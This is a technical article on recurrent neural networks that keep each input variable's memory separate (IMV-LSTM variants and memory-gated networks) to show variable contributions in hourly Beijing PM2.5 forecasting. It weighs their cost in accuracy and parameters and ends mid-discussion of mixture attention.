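# Recurrent forecasting networks that show each input variable's contribution, and what this costs in accuracy

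## Recurrent forecasting and why it hides each input's contribution

Time series forecasting predicts a quantity's future values from its past values, often with the help of other quantities recorded alongside it. Kong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting*, list energy, weather, finance, sales, road traffic and health care among its uses. One standard tool is the recurrent neural network, which processes the records one time step at a time and carries a vector of numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next as its memory. Such networks pick up nonlinear patterns that older statistical models miss, but their calculations don't show how much each input contributed to the forecast.

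Since about 2016, researchers have designed recurrent networks that show each input's contribution within the same calculation that produces the forecast. One can measure how far a user can trust these contributions and how much accuracy the design loses, but only on a concrete task.

### One hour ahead in Beijing

PM2.5 is the mass of fine particles, 2.5 micrometres across or smaller, in a cubic metre of air. Chen (2015), in *Beijing PM2.5*, published hourly readings from the US Embassy in Beijing for 2010 to 2014, 43,824 hours in all, together with weather records from the city's Capital International Airport. The weather records hold seven series: dew point, temperature, air pressure, wind direction, cumulated wind speed, cumulated hours of snow and cumulated hours of rain. Guo, Lin and Antulov-Fantulin (2019), in *Exploring Interpretable LSTM Neural Networks over Multi-Variable Data*,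 cut this material into 41,700 short sequences for training and testing recurrent networks. (The shortfall presumably comes from hours without a pollution reading.)

PM2.5 is the target variable here, the series whose future values one wants. The seven weather series are exogenous variables, which serve only as inputs. The look-back window, the stretch of past observations that goes into one forecast, is ten hours long. The forecast horizon, the distance from the last observation to the forecast, is one hour. Past values of the target go in as well, so if wind direction counts as one number, each hour supplies eight numbers and each forecast rests on eighty. With $x_t$ for the eight numbers of hour $t$ and $T = 10$, the network is a function

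$$\hat y_{T+1} = F(x_1, \dots, x_T),$$

where the hat marks a forecast. To reach further ahead, one can feed each forecast back in as if it were an observation, or train the network to output several hours at once. Kong and colleagues note that outside factors such as weather and holidays matter more at long horizons. One hour ahead, the latest pollution reading is probably a strong guide by itself, which leaves the weather less to add.

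Forecasters use four main measures of error. For $K$ forecasts with errors $e_k = y_k - \hat y_k$, they are

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k |e_k|, \qquad \text{MSE} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k e_k^2, \qquad \text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\text{MSE}}, \qquad \text{MAPE} = \frac{100\%}{K}\sum_k \left|\frac{e_k}{y_k}\right|.$$

The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the misses, in µg/m³. The mean squared error (MSE) averages the squared misses, so large misses count much more, and its square root (RMSE) is in µg/m³ again. If four forecasts miss by 5, 5, 5 and 45, the MAE is 15, the MSE is 525 and the RMSE is 22.9. Four misses of 15 would give an MAE and RMSE of 15. The mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) divides each miss by the true value, so a miss of 10 µg/m³ counts as 5% in heavy smog at 200 µg/m³ and as 100% on a clean day at 10 µg/m³.

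The choice of error measure can change which model looks better. In the Beijing test by Guo and colleagues, boosted decision trees had a lower RMSE than a regularised linear regression (25.28 against 26.31), but the two models had nearly the same MAE (15.93 against 15.91).

### The LSTM

Most of the networks at issue are variants of the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Long Short-Term Memory*, introduced to learn dependencies across long gaps in time. It carries a second vector beside the hidden state $h_t$, the memory cell $c_t$, and controls it with gates, vectors of numbers between 0 and 1 that scale whatever passes through them. One time step runs as follows:

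$$
\begin{aligned}
z_t &= \tanh(W_z x_t + R_z h_{t-1} + b_z) && \text{(candidate)}\\
i_t &= \sigma(W_i x_t + R_i h_{t-1} + b_i) && \text{(input gate)}\\
f_t &= \sigma(W_f x_t + R_f h_{t-1} + b_f) && \text{(forget gate)}\\
o_t &= \sigma(W_o x_t + R_o h_{t-1} + b_o) && \text{(output gate)}\\
c_t &= f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot z_t && \text{(memory cell)}\\
h_t &= o_t \odot \tanh(c_t) && \text{(hidden state)}
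\end{aligned}
$$

The candidate is the new content that may be added to the cell. To compute it, each unit of the network adds a weighted sum of the eight inputs, a weighted sum of the previous hidden state and a constant, then squashes the total into the range from −1 to 1 with the hyperbolic tangent. The gates compute similar sums with their own weights and squash them into the range from 0 to 1 with the logistic function $\sigma(a) = 1/(1+e^{-a})$. The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry. The new cell is the old cell, scaled by the forget gate, plus the candidate, scaled by the input gate. A forget gate that stays close to 1 preserves an old value almost intact for many hours, and one close to 0 erases it. The output gate sets how much of the cell appears in the hidden state. After the tenth hour, a last layer turns $h_{10}$ into the forecast, in the simplest case by one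 more weighted sum. Training adjusts all the weights $W$, $R$ and $b$ to make the forecast error small.

The 1997 LSTM had no forget gate, which later work added. Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2015), in *LSTM*, compared the standard version with eight variants in 5,400 training runs on speech, handwriting and music. No variant did significantly better, and the forget gate was one of the standard version's two most important parts. Their standard version also has "peephole" connections from the cell to the gates, which the equations above and many implementations omit. *How do standard time series forecasting benchmarks translate to finance?* (2026) still includes the LSTM among its forecasters, along with a successor called xLSTM.

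### Where the inputs mix

The product $W x_t$ makes the network hard to interpret because it adds the weighted variables together before any other operation. Suppose a network has one unit and two inputs, past pollution and wind speed, each measured in standard deviations from its mean. The candidate's weights are 0.8 for pollution and −0.6 for wind, all three gates are held at 0.5, and the memory starts empty. In a smoggy, breezy hour, with pollution at 1.0 and wind at 0.5, the sum is 0.8 × 1.0 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5. The candidate is then tanh(0.5) = 0.462, the cell 0.231 and the hidden state 0.114. In a less polluted, calmer hour, with pollution at 0.25 and wind at −0.5, the sum is 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5, so the candidate, cell and hidden state are the same as before. The two hours therefore cannot be told apart from the memory at any later step.

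Even when the inputs are known, there is no obvious way to divide the 0.462 between them. Pollution alone, with wind at its mean, gives tanh(0.8) = 0.664, and wind alone gives tanh(−0.3) = −0.291. These add up to 0.373 rather than 0.462 because tanh is nonlinear.

In a realistic network the gates respond to the inputs too. If the input gate has a weight of 1 on wind, its value is 0.622 in the breezy hour and 0.378 in the still one, so the two hours now leave different cell values, 0.288 and 0.174. A layer with many units may well hold enough information to tell most hours apart, but no unit belongs to a single variable. Wind now acts both as a term in the sum and as a multiplier on pollution's term. Each unit mixes the variables differently, and at the next hour the matrices $R$ mix the units together. After ten hours of this, the network makes its forecast from the resulting vector. Guo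 and colleagues identify the same problem and propose a partitioned memory, in which each variable has its own block of the hidden state.

### Attention

An older way to make a recurrent network more legible is attention, which Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, devised for translation. Earlier systems had squeezed a whole sentence into one vector of fixed length. Attention instead keeps the hidden state $h_j$ of every step and gives each one a score $s_j$, which a small trained network computes. A softmax turns the scores into weights, and the weights form a sum:

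$$\alpha_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}, \qquad g = \sum_j \alpha_j h_j .$$

For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The weights are positive and sum to one. The context vector $g$ then feeds into the rest of the network. In models trained on sentences of up to 50 words, attention raised the BLEU translation score (higher is better) from 17.82 to 26.75. Bahdanau and colleagues also interpreted the weights as the importance of each source word, and their plots of the weights matched English words with French ones sensibly.

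Applying the same attention mechanism to the ten hours of the Beijing window gives ten weights, one per hour. These weights do not separate wind from pollution, because each hidden state $h_j$ already mixes all eight variables. Guo and colleagues call attention over such states a biased measure of variable importance. To weight variables, the softmax has to run over variables instead of hours, and each quantity it weights has to belong to a single variable. Even then, researchers disagree about whether attention weights explain a model's output.

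### Three different numbers

How much the wind mattered may mean different things. One is the *variable weight*, a number the network computes for a variable in one forecast, such as 0.3 for wind at nine this morning. These weights are usually non-negative and sum to one over the variables. A weight of 0.3 doesn't show whether wind raised or lowered the forecast, because the weight multiplies a vector that can do either.

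*Variable importance* describes a whole dataset, so it would help an agency choose which instruments to keep but wouldn't explain tomorrow morning's forecast to a resident. It cannot always be read from the network's weights. Guo and colleagues plotted the weights for individual training sequences from a solar power plant and found it hard to rank the variables from the histograms, so they had the network learn a separate importance vector during training.

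A *contribution* has a sign and a unit, as when wind lowers a forecast by 12 µg/m³. In a linear model, it can be calculated exactly. If the wind coefficient is −2 µg/m³ per metre per second and the wind is 6 m/s above its average, the contribution is −12 µg/m³. Even then, the figure depends on the reference point, and the reduction would be larger if measured against still air instead of average wind. Contributions are probably the most useful of the three quantities for a warning service, but an LSTM does not provide them.

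### Built in or added afterwards

A network with built-in interpretability computes its weights or contributions while producing the forecast, whereas a post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied to a finished model. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that post-hoc explanations cannot be fully faithful, because an explanation that matched the model everywhere would be equivalent to it and make the original unnecessary. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear approximation to its scores, found that race mattered in the approximation, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But age and criminal history correlate with race, so COMPAS might use only those and still produce the same pattern. Similarly, an approximation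 to a pollution forecaster could attribute the effect of temperature to dew point, or the reverse, because the two are correlated.

This argument is a reason to prefer built-in numbers, but it doesn't guarantee that they are accurate. It applies fully only when a person can follow the model's whole calculation. In an LSTM with softmax weights, a person can follow the weighting but not many of the other steps.

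Shapley values are the main post-hoc alternative, and they do provide signed contributions. The idea comes from cooperative game theory: bring the variables into the model one at a time, record how much the output changes as each arrives, and average over every possible order. In the one-unit example, pollution arriving first adds 0.664 and wind then changes the candidate by −0.202; wind arriving first contributes −0.291 and pollution then adds 0.753. The averages are 0.709 for pollution and −0.247 for wind, and they sum to 0.462 as they should. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, whose SHAP software made the method popular, write the contribution of variable $i$ as

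$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr],$$

where $F$ is the set of all variables and $f(S)$ the model's output when it has only the variables in $S$. They showed that no other additive attribution has three properties at once: the contributions sum to the gap between the forecast and a baseline, an absent variable gets zero, and a variable never loses credit when its effect on the output grows. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) works through the proof of uniqueness. The price is computation, plus an awkward assumption. Eight variables have 256 subsets, but the eighty separate inputs of the Beijing window have about 10²⁴, so in practice the software samples. And since a trained LSTM cannot run with the wind missing, the usual shortcut fills the gap with wind values from other hours,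 as if the variables were independent. Weather variables are not, and the network then has to produce outputs for weather that never occurs.

### The quarrel over accuracy

If built-in interpretability did not reduce accuracy, there would be little reason to settle for explanations after the fact. Breiman (2001) gave the classic statement that it does, and called the conflict between simplicity and accuracy the Occam dilemma. He compared single decision trees, which a person can trace, with random forests, which pool the votes of many trees. The forests made fewer errors on all ten datasets. They cut the error from 12.4% to 3.4% on letter recognition, but only from 25.3% to 24.2% on diabetes. Breiman advised going for accuracy first and then trying to understand the result. Gunning and Aha repeated the claim in 2019 on behalf of the US defence research agency. Their paper, *DARPA's Explainable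 Artificial Intelligence Program*, included a "notional" chart with deep learning at the accurate and opaque end and decision trees at the other.

Rudin had already criticised an earlier printing of that chart, which rested on no data and had no units on its axes. Rudin claims that the trade-off is often absent for structured data with meaningful variables. In a project to predict failures in New York City's power grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, and the larger gains came from interpreting the models and correcting the data. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, adds that when outcomes are noisy, so that identical inputs can lead to different results, many models perform about equally well, and some of them are likely to be simple. Rudin concedes that complex networks dominate in recognising objects in images,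 which is not noisy in this sense.

Rudin counts ozone prediction among the noisy problems, and hourly PM2.5 prediction presumably belongs there too. The argument therefore implies that a simple model may do well in Beijing. But Rudin's simple models are sparse trees and additive models that fit on a sheet of paper, so the argument does not imply that an LSTM rebuilt to show each input's contribution will be as accurate as an ordinary one.

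Measurements elsewhere suggest that the loss of accuracy from using an interpretable model is often small. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (Garouani, Mothe and colleagues, 2025) cites a comparison on 16 pharmaceutical classification tasks in which the best transparent model trailed random forests by less than 5% in accuracy on average. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) found an AUC (the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one) of 0.917 for a black box and 0.900 for an additive model. Contrary to Rudin, it leans towards keeping the more accurate black box and explaining it afterwards. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compared interpretable models with one another and found that the more expressive ones take far more computing time, which accuracy figures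 don't show. *Improving Explanations* (2026) still describes it as contentious whether the trade-off exists. None of these comparisons is between an ordinary recurrent forecaster and one that keeps its inputs separate.

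## Giving each input variable its own memory

An ordinary LSTM adds its input variables together, so they can no longer be told apart. A partitioned memory omits that addition and gives each variable its own block of the hidden state, which receives new content only from that variable.

*An Interpretable LSTM Neural Network for Autoregressive Exogenous Model* (Guo, Lin and Lu, 2018), a workshop paper, described such a network and named it the multi-variable LSTM. Later that year, *Multi-variable LSTM neural network for autoregressive exogenous model* (Guo and Lin, 2018) kept the memory cell and added a fuller procedure for combining the blocks. In 2019 Guo and colleagues renamed the design IMV-LSTM, for interpretable multi-variable LSTM, and gave it two versions. IMV-Full uses the memory cell of the 2018 networks, whose gates respond to all variables at once. IMV-Tensor gives each variable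 its own gates as well as its own memory.

### One row per variable

With $N$ variables and $d$ units for each, the hidden state at hour $t$ is a table of $N$ rows and $d$ columns:

$$H_t = [h_t^1, \dots, h_t^N]^\top \in \mathbb{R}^{N \times d}, \qquad D = N \cdot d .$$

In the Beijing example, eight variables with ten units each make a table of 80 numbers, so the layer size $D$ is 80. The row $h_t^n$ is the memory of variable $n$. Both versions compute the candidate row by row:

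$$z_t^n = \tanh(W_z^n x_t^n + R_z^n h_{t-1}^n + b_z^n), \qquad n = 1, \dots, N .$$

For wind speed, $x_t^n$ is the wind reading at hour $t$, $W_z^n$ holds ten weights for that reading, $R_z^n$ is a 10 by 10 matrix that multiplies the previous hour's wind row, and $b_z^n$ holds ten constants. The sum includes no terms from other variables.

This amounts to an ordinary LSTM candidate with most weights fixed at zero. An ordinary layer of 80 units has 6,400 weights from the old hidden state to the candidate. The partition keeps 800 of them, in eight square blocks along the diagonal of the matrix, and 80 of the 640 weights on the inputs. A program stacks the eight small matrices and multiplies each by its own row in a single operation, which Guo and colleagues call a tensor-dot.

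The one-unit network in the last section produced 0.462 for both hours. With one unit per variable and the same weights, the two hours give different values. The smoggy, breezy hour gives a pollution candidate of tanh(0.8) = 0.664 and a wind candidate of tanh(−0.3) = −0.291. The less polluted, calmer hour gives 0.197 for pollution and 0.291 for wind.

### IMV-Tensor: separate gates

In IMV-Tensor, the gates follow the same rule as the candidate:

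$$
\begin{aligned}
i_t^n &= \sigma(W_i^n x_t^n + R_i^n h_{t-1}^n + b_i^n)\\
f_t^n &= \sigma(W_f^n x_t^n + R_f^n h_{t-1}^n + b_f^n)\\
o_t^n &= \sigma(W_o^n x_t^n + R_o^n h_{t-1}^n + b_o^n)\\
c_t^n &= f_t^n \odot c_{t-1}^n + i_t^n \odot z_t^n\\
h_t^n &= o_t^n \odot \tanh(c_t^n)
\end{aligned}
$$

Every quantity has the same superscript $n$, so these are the equations of a small LSTM that reads one series. IMV-Tensor is therefore $N$ LSTMs running in parallel, as Guo and colleagues point out. The rows do not interact until after the last hour of the look-back window, when an attention mechanism combines them into one forecast.

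The separation is exact, and replacing the whole wind record with random numbers doesn't change the other seven rows at all. This holds for any weights, so it doesn't need testing after training. It is the strongest guarantee about memory that any of these recurrent designs provides.

Partitioning the memory guarantees which variable each row depends on, but it doesn't make the memory longer. Kurochkin (2020), in *Discovering long term dependencies in noisy time series data using deep learning*, trained this cell, an ordinary LSTM and convolutional networks on ten artificial datasets in which one series affects another up to 250 steps later. A separate procedure then looked for the inputs that each trained network needed. It found true dependencies in only two of the ten datasets with the partitioned network, in none with the LSTM, and in all ten with the best convolutional network.

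Papers use the names of these networks inconsistently. Kurochkin gives only the IMV-Tensor equations and calls them IMV-LSTM, so a result for "IMV-LSTM" may apply to only one version. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *DeLELSTM*, run the same cell beside an ordinary LSTM and call it a "tensorized LSTM", a name that an unrelated network already had.

### IMV-Full: shared gates

IMV-Full keeps the row-by-row candidate but computes its gates as an ordinary LSTM does. Let $\mathrm{vec}(H_{t-1})$ be the table of the previous hour written out as one list of $D$ numbers, and $\mathrm{vec}(Z_t)$ the same for the candidates. Then

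$$
\begin{aligned}
i_t &= \sigma(W_i x_t + R_i\,\mathrm{vec}(H_{t-1}) + b_i)\\
f_t &= \sigma(W_f x_t + R_f\,\mathrm{vec}(H_{t-1}) + b_f)\\
o_t &= \sigma(W_o x_t + R_o\,\mathrm{vec}(H_{t-1}) + b_o)\\
c_t &= f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \mathrm{vec}(Z_t)\\
\mathrm{vec}(H_t) &= o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $x_t$ has no superscript because it holds all eight readings. Each gate value, including those that control the pollution row, depends on every variable's latest reading and on every row of the old memory. Guo and Lin chose this so that the network could use correlations between the variables.

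It also lets information about one variable into another's row. In the network with one unit per variable, if pollution is 1.0 in two different hours and the memory starts empty each time, the pollution candidate is 0.664 in both. Suppose the pollution row's input gate has a weight of 1 on wind. In a breezy hour, with wind at 0.5, the gate is 0.622 and the pollution cell becomes 0.413. In a still hour, with wind at −0.5, the gate is 0.378 and the cell becomes 0.251. The pollution cell is 39% lower in the still hour, even though pollution was the same.

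Guo and colleagues reply that gates only scale the candidate and the old cell, so each row stays linked to its variable. Guo and Lin had made a stronger claim, as a theorem, that each row encodes information only from its own variable. In the proof, they concede that the gates mix information from all inputs, but argue that multiplying by a gate leaves the candidate's content specific to its variable.

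This reasoning shows that no wind term is ever added to the pollution row, and that a row would stay at zero if all its candidates were zero. But the theorem as stated is false, because a number multiplied by a function of the wind is also a function of the wind. From the second hour on, the wind also affects the candidate, which depends on the row's previous hidden state, and the gates have already scaled that state.

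Scaling can also change the direction of an effect. Suppose a unit in the pollution row holds 0.6 from earlier hours and the new candidate is −0.5. With a forget gate of 0.9 and an input gate of 0.3, the unit's new value is 0.54 − 0.15 = 0.39. With the two gate values swapped, it is 0.18 − 0.45 = −0.27. If wind sets the gates, it determines whether this pollution unit ends up positive or negative.

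The worst case is a variable that hardly changes. Snow is rare in Beijing, so the cumulated hours of snow stay at zero for weeks. The snow row's candidates still differ from zero because of the constants $b_z^n$ and the row's own past. In IMV-Full, gates that respond to wind and pressure can multiply these candidates hour after hour, and the snow row then holds information about wind and pressure. A large variable weight for snow would then be misleading. In IMV-Tensor, a snow row with constant input changes in the same way in every window, regardless of the other weather variables.

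A trained IMV-Full network may use this route a lot or a little, depending on the data and the training run. A builder can measure this by shuffling the wind series, running the network again and recording how much the other rows change. If they hardly change, the row labels are nearly as reliable as in IMV-Tensor. Without such a check, it seems safest to describe the pollution row of IMV-Full as pollution filtered by the other variables.

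### Parameters and cost per step

The partition also gives the network far fewer parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), at least for a given layer size. An ordinary LSTM layer has four parts, the candidate and three gates, and each needs $D \cdot N$ weights for the inputs, $D^2$ for the old hidden state and $D$ constants. With $N = 8$ and $D = 80$, that is 640 + 6,400 + 80 = 7,120 parameters per part. A partitioned part needs $d$ weights for the input, $d^2$ for the old hidden state and $d$ constants for each of the eight rows, or 8 × (10 + 100 + 10) = 960. IMV-Full partitions one of the four parts, and IMV-Tensor partitions all four.

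| Recurrent layer, $N=8$, $D=80$ | Parameters | Weight multiplications per time step | Order of the cost per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LSTM | 4 × 7,120 = 28,480 | 28,160 | $D^2 + ND$ |
| IMV-Full | 3 × 7,120 + 960 = 22,320 | 22,000 | $D^2 + ND$ |
| IMV-Tensor | 4 × 960 = 3,840 | 3,520 | $D^2/N + D$ |

The number of multiplications per hour equals the number of parameters minus the constants, since each weight is used in one multiplication per hour. The figures leave out the layers that later turn the rows into a forecast. They agree with the general formulas of Guo and colleagues, in which IMV-Full saves $(N-1)D + (1-1/N)D^2$ parameters against an ordinary LSTM of the same size, and IMV-Tensor saves four times as much. IMV-Full cannot save more than a quarter of the parameters, however many variables there are, because its three gates stay full size. IMV-Tensor needs $1/N$ as many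 multiplications as the ordinary LSTM.

Equal layer size is a somewhat arbitrary basis for comparison, though, because IMV-Tensor could use the parameters it saves for longer rows. With 29 units per variable instead of ten, it has 28,768 parameters, about as many as the ordinary LSTM with 80 units. A comparison of forecast errors can therefore give the two networks the same number of units or about the same number of parameters, but not both.

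### What the partition rules out

IMV-Tensor does not let variables interact inside the memory. Suppose pollution builds up in hours that are both damp and still. A unit in an ordinary LSTM can detect when an hour is both and keep a running count of such hours. IMV-Tensor has a dew-point row, which can count damp hours, and a wind row, which can count still ones. If six out of ten hours were damp and six were still, anywhere from two to six could have been both. To find the exact number, the rows would have to store which hours were damp and which were still, and a later part of the network would have to match them up. The attention mechanism that follows in IMV-LSTM does not do this, because it scores each variable's history separately.

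IMV-Full can count hours that are both damp and still. Training only has to set the dew-point row's input gate to open when the wind is weak. The row then holds useful information about both dew point and wind, but the network attributes all of it to dew point, through the same mechanism as the leak described above. Any interaction between variables in the gates therefore makes it less clear which variable a row's contribution comes from.

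It is less clear whether the interaction improves accuracy. Guo and Lin compared the shared-gate network with a variant that had an independent recurrent network for each variable. Shared gates lowered RMSE by 1% to 2.3% on all four datasets, and the largest gain came, as one would expect, on artificial data in which two of the inputs jointly drive the target. A year later, however, IMV-Tensor had a lower RMSE than IMV-Full on all three main datasets of Guo and colleagues, by less than 1% for Beijing's pollution and for solar power but by 40% for indoor temperature. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, IMV-Full was usually more accurate, with an RMSE of 2.03 against 2.61 for electricity consumption. Neither version is more accurate in general, so a builder who wants the more accurate one has to try both on the data at hand.

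Guo and colleagues suggest, as future work, adding rows for combinations of variables, each with its own entry in the importance vector. Eight variables form 28 pairs. If each pair had a row of ten units that took in both readings and had its own gates, the 28 rows would need 14,560 parameters. Adding the eight single rows would bring the total to 18,400, still fewer than in the ordinary LSTM, and each interaction would be labelled with the variables involved. But there would be 36 rows to interpret instead of eight, and a pair row can also learn effects that depend on only one of its variables, so the weights could shift between single and pair rows without changing the forecast.

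Wang and colleagues also name missing interactions as a limitation of their network. *Interpretable deep convolutional model for nonlinear multivariate time series in complex systems* (2025) presents a non-recurrent forecaster that selects the relevant series and time lags with a sparse mask, then assigns a signed coefficient to each selected interaction.

### Other ways of dividing a memory

The rows of a table-shaped hidden state do not have to correspond to input variables. *Wider and Deeper, Cheaper and Faster* (He, Gao and colleagues, 2017) introduced the first network called a tensorized LSTM, which partly inspired the multi-variable LSTM. The tensorized LSTM's hidden state is a table of $P$ rows and $M$ columns. A weight matrix mixes all the input variables, and the result enters next to the top row. At each step, a small set of weights slides down the table, as in a convolutional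 network, and updates each row from its neighbours. The content moves down the table over time, and the network reads its output from the bottom row some steps later.

The rows thus behave like the stacked layers of a deep network, as He and colleagues point out. Since all rows share one set of weights, enlarging the table adds no parameters. In their tests on predicting the next character of Wikipedia text, greater depth also barely changed the running time. The aim was to add capacity efficiently, and no row represents a particular input variable such as wind.

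The Memory-Gated Recurrent Network does tie its memories to variables and then merges them. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Memory-Gated Recurrent Networks*, built it from gated recurrent units (GRUs), a simpler relative of the LSTM that has two gates and no separate memory cell. They divide the inputs into groups, which may contain a single variable each. Group $k$ has its own memory $h_t^k$, with a candidate $\tilde h_t^k$, a reset gate $r_t^k$ and an update gate $u_t^k$ that all depend on that group alone:

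$$
\tilde h_t^k = \tanh\bigl(W^k x_t^k + r_t^k \odot (R^k h_{t-1}^k) + b^k\bigr), \qquad
h_t^k = (1-u_t^k) \odot h_{t-1}^k + u_t^k \odot \tilde h_t^k .
$$

A joint memory $h_t$ then takes in the candidates of all groups:

$$
\tilde h_t = \tanh\Bigl(\sum_k V^k \tilde h_t^k + b\Bigr), \qquad
h_t = (1-u_t) \odot h_{t-1} + u_t \odot \tilde h_t ,
$$

where the joint update gate $u_t$ depends on all inputs and on the old joint memory. The joint memory receives the groups' candidates rather than their finished memories, so that it gets only what is new and decides with its own gate how much to keep. With eight groups of ten units and a joint memory of 20, this comes to 5,080 parameters, not many more than IMV-Tensor.

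The joint memory combines the groups at every step, so it can count hours that are both damp and still. But the forecast comes from this memory, which mixes all groups just as the LSTM's hidden state mixes all variables, and the network reports no weight for any group. Although the group memories are as separate as the rows of IMV-Tensor, a user still needs a post-hoc explanation to learn how much the wind contributed to the forecast.

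Zhang and colleagues tested the accuracy of their Memory-Gated Recurrent Network on simulated pairs of financial series for which they could calculate the lowest achievable mean squared error. They compared it with an ordinary LSTM and with an earlier design, the channel-wise LSTM, which has one LSTM per variable and feeds their outputs to another LSTM. Every model had about 1,800 parameters. The ordinary LSTM's error was 2.87% above the minimum, the channel-wise LSTM's 1.34%, and the Memory-Gated Recurrent Network's 1.11%. On intensive-care records, the AUC for predicting whether a patient will die within 24 hours was 0.892, 0.906 and 0.911, respectively. Zhang and colleagues designed the simulated task to reward separate and joint memories, so the result there is unsurprising, but the hospital data suggest that giving variables their own memory can improve accuracy, apart from any benefit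 to interpretation.

### Choices for a builder

The number of units per variable matters because each row's parameter count grows roughly with the square of that number. Guo and colleagues tried 10, 15, 20 and 25 units per variable, and Wang and colleagues tried 32, 64 and 128. With eight variables, IMV-Tensor has 3,840 parameters at 10 units, 21,600 at 25 and 532,480 at 128, while IMV-Full has 130,800 at 25 units. A row in the Beijing example summarises only ten readings of one variable, so a short row is probably enough there. Longer windows or several columns per variable would be reasons to try more units.

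Several input columns can share a row, because the equations allow $x_t^n$ to be a short vector instead of a single number. For example, a category such as wind direction, coded as several columns of zeros and ones, belongs in one row. In the hospital records, Zhang and colleagues had 76 input columns for 17 clinical variables. They put all of each variable's columns in one group, including a flag for whether anyone had taken the measurement at that hour.

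Grouping different variables is a harder choice. Wind speed and wind direction could share a row called "wind". The memory could then learn how they interact, and their single weight would have a clear meaning, but nobody could split it between them afterwards. Correlated inputs are the best candidates for grouping, because a network can often use either one. Guo and colleagues say this is why air pressure ranked high for Beijing, because pressure and dew point carry overlapping information and one of them was enough. When only the forecast matters, Zhang and colleagues recommend starting with one group per variable and trying other groupings during tuning. In their simulation, one group per variable came closer to the minimum (1.11% above it) than the grouping that looked natural, which kept each series together with its own parameters (1.25%).

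With 80 or more variables, IMV-Full's gates become so large that IMV-Tensor is the better choice. Guo and colleagues tested IMV-LSTM on minute-by-minute values of the NASDAQ 100 stock index, with the share prices of 81 companies as exogenous variables, which makes 82 rows. At ten units per row, IMV-Full would have about 2.2 million parameters, for a training set of 35,100 minutes, while IMV-Tensor would have 39,360. An ordinary LSTM with 80 units would have 52,160 on the same inputs, so IMV-Tensor is still the smallest, though no longer by much. Adding a row for every pair of variables isn't feasible here, since there would be 3,321 of them.

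Guo and colleagues also tried reducing the number of variables. They trained their networks once, kept the half of the variables with the highest importance and trained again. On their three main datasets the errors stayed about the same, and the time for one pass through the training data fell from about 16 to 11 seconds for IMV-Tensor. Even more variables could be dropped from the stock data, where nine of the 82 series accounted for 95% of the total importance.

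Two of the 81 share prices in the same ranking, FOXA and FOX, are two classes of stock in one company, 21st Century Fox, and normally move almost in step. Yet FOXA has an importance of 0.145, the second highest of all, and FOX has 0.0002. Pruning FOX would do little harm to the forecast, but a reader of the ranking would wrongly conclude that one class of the stock drives the index and the other is irrelevant. Putting the two in one row avoids this, so it makes sense to look for near-duplicates before assigning rows, for example by computing the correlations between all inputs.

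## Combining the separate memories into one forecast

After ten hours of the Beijing data, IMV-LSTM's memory is a table of eight rows, one per variable. Guo and colleagues have each row produce its own forecast of PM2.5, and the network averages the eight forecasts using weights that it computes for each window. They call this mixture attention, and it works the same way in IMV-Full and IMV-Tensor. Feeding the whole table into one final layer would also give a single forecast, but it would mix the variables together and undo their separation.

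### Eight forecasts and a weighted mean

The calculation begins with the same attention over time as in the translation models, but each variable has its own scoring function $a_n$ and its own context vector:

$$\alpha_t^n = \frac{\exp a_n(h_t^n)}{\sum_k \exp a_n(h_k^n)}, \qquad g^n = \sum_t \alpha_t^n h_t^n .$$

For example, a wind row with one unit might have hidden states of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 over three hours. Scores of 0, 1 and 2 give these states weights of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67, so the context, which is the weighted sum of the states, is 0.48. The network summarises the wind as the last hidden state and the context, (0.6, 0.48). With ten units per row, the summary would have 20 numbers.

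Each summary then yields a forecast of its own in the form of a Gaussian, or bell curve:

$$(\mu_n, \tau_n) = \varphi_n(h_T^n \oplus g^n),$$

where $\oplus$ joins two vectors end to end and $\varphi_n$ is a small network belonging to variable $n$. The mean $\mu_n$ is a forecast of next hour's PM2.5 from that row alone, in µg/m³. The standard deviation $\tau_n$ measures how far off it is likely to be.

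Finally, a function $v$ that all variables share scores each summary. A softmax over variables produces the variable weights, and the forecast is the weighted mean:

$$w_n = \frac{\exp v(h_T^n \oplus g^n)}{\sum_k \exp v(h_T^k \oplus g^k)}, \qquad \hat y_{T+1} = \sum_{n=1}^N w_n \mu_n .$$

With three variables, the past pollution row might forecast 50 µg/m³, the dew-point row 80 and the wind row 20. If their weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the combined forecast is 30 + 24 + 2 = 56 µg/m³.

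The word "mixture" refers to the probability distribution behind this average:

$$p(y_{T+1} \mid X) = \sum_{n=1}^N w_n \, \mathcal N(y_{T+1};\, \mu_n, \tau_n^2).$$

The model treats each hour's pollution level as if one variable were picked at random, with probability $w_n$ for variable $n$, and the level were then drawn from that variable's bell curve. If all three curves in the example have a standard deviation of 10, the mixture has a standard deviation of 20.6, because the curves are centered on different pollution levels.

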